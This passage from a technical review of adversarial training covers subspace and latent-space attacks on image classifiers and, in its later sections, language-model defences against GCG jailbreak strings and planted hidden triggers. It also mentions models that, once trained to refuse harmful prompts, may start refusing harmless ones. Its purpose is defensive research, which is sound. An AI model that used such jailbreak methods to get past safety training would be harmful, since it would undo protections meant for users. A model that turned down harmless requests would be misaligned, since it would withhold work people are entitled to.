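Restricting attacks to principal components gives a cleaner test, because no decoder alters the images and the whole-input and subspace attacks use the same ℓ2 radius. Xiao and colleagues computed the components separately for each class and used a wide residual network and an attack radius of 0.5. On CIFAR-10, the undefended network's accuracy was 5.3% under unrestricted attacks, 12% under attacks restricted to the top 500 of the 3,072 components, and 22% under attacks restricted to the bottom 500.

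Networks were then trained against attacks in subspaces of different sizes. Training against the top 100 components gave 96.17% clean accuracy, the highest in the series, but no gain in robustness against whole-input attacks. Training against the bottom components never gave higher clean accuracy than ordinary training. On CIFAR-100, top-100 training matched the clean accuracy of ordinary training. These results support the predictions that restricted training loses little clean accuracy and gives little protection against attacks outside its subspace.

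In the models with known parameters, ordinary training already reaches the lowest clean error, so these models can't explain a gain in clean accuracy. Any gain has to come from learning on a finite sample. Xiao and colleagues suggest that attacks along the top components act as extra training data and shift the distribution only slightly, while attacks along the bottom components shift it enough to cancel the benefit.

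Some of the published figures for this experiment can't be right. The paper gives clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 92.14% after ordinary training and 95.71% after adversarial training. That would mean adversarial training raised accuracy by 3.6 points on CIFAR-10, even though it lowered accuracy by 13 points on CIFAR-100 in the same experiment. The 95.71% figure also nearly equals the highest clean accuracy, 95.74%, among the 20 networks that Bunzel lists for this attack. The two numbers were most likely swapped. In that case, the loss from adversarial training would be 3.6 points, close to Bunzel's average of 3.5, and the gain from top-100 training would be about 0.5 points instead of an implausible 4.0.

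The results for the top and bottom components also contradict the heading above them, which states that attacks along the top components do more damage. For attacks on the adversarially trained network in 1,000 dimensions, the text gives an accuracy of 58.74% for the bottom components and 66.43% for the top ones. Swapping the labels would fix that, but both figures are also well below the 73.22% that the paper reports for an unconfined attack. An attacker confined to 1,000 directions can't do more damage than an unconfined one with the same radius, so the figures probably come from different radii or different networks, or else the unconfined attack failed to find good perturbations.

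The CIFAR-100 results have a similar discrepancy. The main text gives 43.92% robust accuracy after whole-input training, but the appendix gives 24.60%. Training against the bottom 3,000 components reached 42.89%, which is either slightly below whole-input training or far above it, depending on which figure is correct. The evidence that whole-input training leaves networks especially weak along the top components therefore needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

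### Eigenvalues of attacked images

To test the prediction about low-variance directions, Xiao and colleagues attacked the training images of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and compared the eigenvalues of the attacked sets with those of the clean sets. When they attacked the network trained against whole-input attacks, the smallest eigenvalues rose and the largest stayed about the same. Latent-space attacks on the network trained against such attacks raised the ten largest eigenvalues but did not change the smallest. Both patterns match the formulas for the learned variances.

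The whole-input result is weak evidence. With pixel values between 0 and 1, independent noise of ±8/255 on every pixel would add about 0.001 to every eigenvalue. This increase would be negligible for the largest eigenvalues but conspicuous for the smallest, even without adversarial training. A comparison with random noise of the same size would show whether the attack actually targets narrow directions. Noise is less likely to explain the latent-space result, because noise on the pixels wouldn't single out the top components.

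The measurement also describes the attacked images, not the network. In the Gaussian model it would describe both, because the learner fits its covariance to the attacked data. An image classifier fits no covariance, so larger eigenvalues in the attacked images don't show that the network relies less on those directions.

### Accuracy from one kind of example, robustness from the other

Stutz and colleagues argued in 2019 that on-manifold robustness is essentially ordinary generalisation. *Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training* (Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar view, that on-manifold examples improve generalisation, and adds that off-manifold examples improve robustness. The top-100 experiment fits this account well, but the CIFAR-10 latent training fits only if the autoencoder caused the loss of accuracy.

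This account also conflicts with the advice from Xiao and colleagues to give on-manifold examples more attention in robust training. In their own table, nearly all the protection against whole-input attacks came from whole-input examples, which supports Altinisik and colleagues on ordinary robustness. On-manifold examples are still useful for defending against latent-space attacks, or for recovering some clean accuracy through joint training.

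Altinisik and colleagues use the idea to explain why adversarial training affects different networks differently. The intrinsic dimension of a layer is roughly the number of directions in which its activations vary appreciably. They find that this dimension is low in the early layers of image networks and of decoder-based language models, which generate text. In encoder-based models, which turn a text into a representation for tasks such as classification, it is low in the later layers. Input attacks should therefore be mostly off-manifold for image networks, which gain robustness but lose accuracy, and mostly on-manifold for encoders, which gain little robustness and lose little accuracy. Their method for encoders perturbs the layer with the lowest intrinsic dimension. It improved robustness, generalised about as well as standard training, and cut computing time by 25–33%.

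In the Gaussian models, defending directions that carry no information about the label does not lower clean accuracy, at least with unlimited data. This suggests that if whole-input training lowers the accuracy of image networks because it defends off-manifold directions, then either those directions help to identify the object or the networks have too little data to learn the other directions well.

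### How many directions an attacker needs

Top-component training may also be cheap simply because an attack in 100 directions is weak. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, measured how the success of PGD depends on the dimension of the subspace. They attacked networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and drew a new random subspace for each image. For an attack in $k$ of $d$ dimensions with an ℓp radius $\varepsilon$ and $p>1$, the success rate depended almost entirely on

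$$\varepsilon\left(\frac kd\right)^{1/q},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

For a given amount of damage, the required ℓ2 radius is inversely proportional to the square root of the fraction of dimensions the attacker can reach, and the required ℓ∞ radius is inversely proportional to the fraction itself. An attacker who can reach only 1% of the dimensions therefore needs ten times the ℓ2 radius, or a hundred times the ℓ∞ radius, to do the same damage as one who can reach them all.

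A linear classifier behaves in the same way. The earlier calculation for random subspaces gave the square root for ℓ2 attacks, and an ℓ∞ attack on $k$ randomly chosen pixels reduces the margin on average by a fraction $k/d$ of the reduction from a full attack. Deep networks follow the same rule, which is decent evidence that they are close to linear over the distances an attacker uses.

Godfrey and colleagues report that attack success dropped substantially only when the attacker controlled less than about 10% of the dimensions. The formula contains no such threshold. It probably appeared because the perturbation radii were several times larger than a whole-input attack needs, so attacks still usually succeeded when limited to a small share of the dimensions.

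For the CIFAR-10 experiment, the formula implies that an attack of radius 0.5 in 100 random directions is about as strong as a whole-input attack of radius 0.09. Training against such a weak attack should change a network very little. The comparison is rough because principal components aren't random directions, and subspaces of equal dimension can differ a good deal, as the accuracies of 12% under the top-500 attack and 22% under the bottom-500 attack show. Godfrey and colleagues also stress that their figures are averages and that particular subspaces can be much more dangerous.

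### Directions computed from the network

Principal components describe the data and take no account of what the classifier does with them. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, compute a small subspace from the network itself, and recompute it for each input. Their method uses the fact that a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero, acts on a given vector $z$ as a projection:

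$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=(I-vv^\top)z,\qquad v=\frac{z-|z|}{\big\|z-|z|\big\|}$$

Here $|z|$ takes the absolute value of each entry. For $z=(3,-4)$, the vector $v$ is $(0,-1)$, and the projection gives $(3,0)$. Carrying the change made at layer $\ell$ back through the earlier weight matrices gives a direction in input space:

$$\psi_\ell=W_1^\top W_2^\top\cdots W_\ell^\top\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(z_\ell)-z_\ell\big)$$

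Each ReLU layer adds one such direction. The MNIST network in the experiments has seven ReLU layers after Johnson and Rim rewrite its pooling layers in that form, so the subspace has 7 dimensions out of 784.

The projection test checks whether attacks depend on those directions. AutoAttack, with each perturbation limited to 10% of the image's ℓ2 norm, cut the network's accuracy by 28.01 points. When Johnson and Rim removed the part of each perturbation that lay in the seven-dimensional subspace, the drop in accuracy shrank to 9.20 points. When they removed seven random directions instead, the drop was 25.42 points.

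Their conclusion that adversarial perturbations lie in this subspace is stronger than the test supports. Seven random directions account for under 1% of a typical perturbation's squared length, yet removing them defeated some attacks, presumably because those attacks only just crossed the decision boundary. Removing the part of a perturbation that lies in the subspace can therefore defeat an attack even if most of the perturbation lies outside the subspace. Moving images along the subspace's seven directions one at a time, with steps up to three times the limit, cut accuracy by only 7.8 points, compared with 1.9 for random directions. So the attacks depend heavily on these directions but usually need others as well.

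During training, the method skips the attacker's search. It computes the vector of changes that each ReLU layer's correction would make to the network's final scores, and penalises the network if adding a multiple of that vector would change the label. One pass through the training images took 12.7 seconds, as long as adversarial training with 2.8 PGD steps. Adversarial training with 40 steps took 110.5 seconds, 8.7 times as long.

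The method's clean accuracy was 99.53%, compared with 99.48% for ordinary training and 99.46% for 40-step training. These differences are only a few test images, so MNIST is too easy to show whether the method lowers clean accuracy. The 99.53% also comes from the best of 25 training runs, and simpler settings of the penalty lowered accuracy by one or two points. Robust accuracy was as follows at three ℓ2 radii, each given as a share of the image's length.

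| Radius (% of image length) | Ordinary training (%) | Low-rank method (%) | 40-step PGD training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.6 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| 7.5 | 88.4 | 94.9 | 96.6 |
| 15 | 17.5 | 60.3 | 76.0 |

Johnson and Rim emphasise that their method matches PGD training at small radii, but even the undefended network gets 98.6% right at a radius of 2%, so there is hardly anything to defend against. The results at larger radii are more interesting because training on a handful of network-specific directions gave substantial protection against unconfined attacks, while training on the top 100 principal components did not. This fits the Gaussian result that a defence works when it covers the directions in which the classifier is most exposed, whatever the variance of the data along them.

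### Hidden activations in language models

Text consists of discrete tokens (words or pieces of words), so an attacker can't shift it slightly as they can with pixels. Searching for harmful token strings during training is slow. Latent adversarial training avoids that search by perturbing the model's hidden activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. The name is confusing here because the method has no generator and never decodes the perturbed activations into an input.

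Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split the network into an early part $f$ and a late part $g$ and solve

$$\min_\theta\sum_i\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

One experiment perturbed the activations after layer 4 of 32 in the chat model Llama-2-7B. The hope is that disturbing the model's internal concepts will guard against failures that nobody has found an input for yet, such as those caused by hidden triggers planted in the training data. The method is not meant to resist an attacker who can edit activations.

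Casper and colleagues compare latent training with adversarial training at the input, or at the word embeddings for text. In image classification, latent training gave the best combinations of clean accuracy and robustness to unfamiliar attacks. In text classification, its advantage was small. In text generation, it matched or beat embedding-level training at making the model forget undesirable text, but was worse at removing planted triggers on one of two datasets. The results were also sensitive to the choice of layer. These comparisons show that latent training usually reduces performance less than another kind of adversarial training does, but they don't show that it leaves performance intact.

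Adversarial training can severely reduce a model's ordinary usefulness compared with no adversarial training. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, perturbed the embeddings of harmful prompts in six small open-weight models and trained the models to give safe answers anyway. They measured usefulness by how often a judge model rated a model's answers above those of an older reference model. The attack in the table, GCG, appends an optimised string of tokens to a harmful request.

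| Model | Win rate before (%) | Win rate after (%) | GCG success before (%) | GCG success after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 76.9 | 36.7 | 84.6 | 12.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 91.0 | 15.8 | 74.6 | 7.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | 86.7 | 67.5 | 41.0 | 23.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.0 | 45.7 | 11.2 | 3.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.1 | 77.1 | 71.2 | 20.6 |
| Gemma-2B | 64.0 | 41.8 | 41.8 | 18.0 |

The average win rate fell from 83% to 47%. This drop may have little to do with the accuracy loss in the Gaussian models. A model that learns to refuse harmful prompts can also start refusing harmless ones or answering them curtly, and a win rate doesn't show which of these lowered it.

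The theory in the same paper comes closer to the Gaussian results. Fu and Wang study a simplified transformer that reads examples of a linear relationship and predicts the next value, with an attacker who perturbs the embedded examples. They replace the training loss with an upper bound that they can minimise exactly. The solution contains the factor

$$\big(E\,\Gamma\Lambda E^\top+\varepsilon^2\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)\,I\big)^{-1}$$

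where $E$ is the embedding matrix, $\Lambda$ is the covariance of the inputs, and $\Gamma$ is close to $\Lambda$ when the prompt contains many examples. The attack adds the same constant in every direction of the embedding space, just as the best rule against a whole-input attack on two Gaussian classes replaces $\Sigma$ by $\Sigma+\tau I$. In both cases the low-variance directions lose the most influence.

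Fu and Wang prove an upper bound on the error under attacks on the original inputs, and its main term falls as the embedding radius grows. This helps explain why perturbing embeddings protects against attacks made of tokens. They don't bound the loss of ordinary performance, but their formula implies that, for a fixed embedding matrix, any positive radius gives worse clean predictions than $\varepsilon=0$.

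The bound also suggests keeping the embedding matrix's singular values (the factors by which it stretches different directions) close together. A penalty for this raised the win rate considerably for Vicuna and Mistral but lowered it for the other four models, including a 16-point drop for Llama-3.1. The comparison doesn't isolate the penalty's effect, because the runs that used it also gave the adversarial part of the loss a fifth of the weight.

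In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the attacker can perturb hidden activations in any direction at the chosen tokens, but training can adjust the activations only within a low-dimensional subspace. Combined with a smaller stand-in model for computing the attacks, this cut the computation per training step by 29.6% on average but moderately reduced robustness. Correcting only the last token was not enough, because the model's attention mechanism carries over the perturbation from earlier tokens.

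An attack on a subspace of principal components uses only some of the whole-input attacker's options, whereas an attack on hidden activations can produce states that correspond to no input, as Casper and colleagues point out. Training against hidden-activation attacks can therefore reduce accuracy to protect against situations that never occur. Casper and colleagues regard the additional states as an advantage, because they may cover failures that a search over inputs would miss.

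The meaning of the radius also depends on the network. In the two-dimensional Gaussian example, with variances 1 and 0.04, a fixed first layer that multiplies the second coordinate by five makes the classes round in the hidden layer. Training the rest of a linear classifier against hidden ℓ2 attacks then doesn't change the labels it assigns, so clean accuracy stays the same, but a whole-input attack of radius 0.3 still causes 14.9% error. If the layer also tripled both coordinates, the same hidden radius would allow only a third as much movement in the input. Principal components are fixed during training, whereas a network that can adjust its early layers can weaken attacks of a fixed hidden radius by enlarging its activations.

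Gaussian theory can still be useful for hidden activations. In *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026) fit one Gaussian per class to the features that a pretrained network computes from images, and classify each image by the Gaussian that best fits its features. From the fitted means and covariances, they calculate a distance within which no change to the features can alter the label. They then use a limit on how fast the features change with the image to turn this into a guarantee about pixels. They prove that the share of images with such a guarantee falls only gradually as the features depart from a Gaussian mixture, and report accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet that is competitive with other methods offering guarantees.
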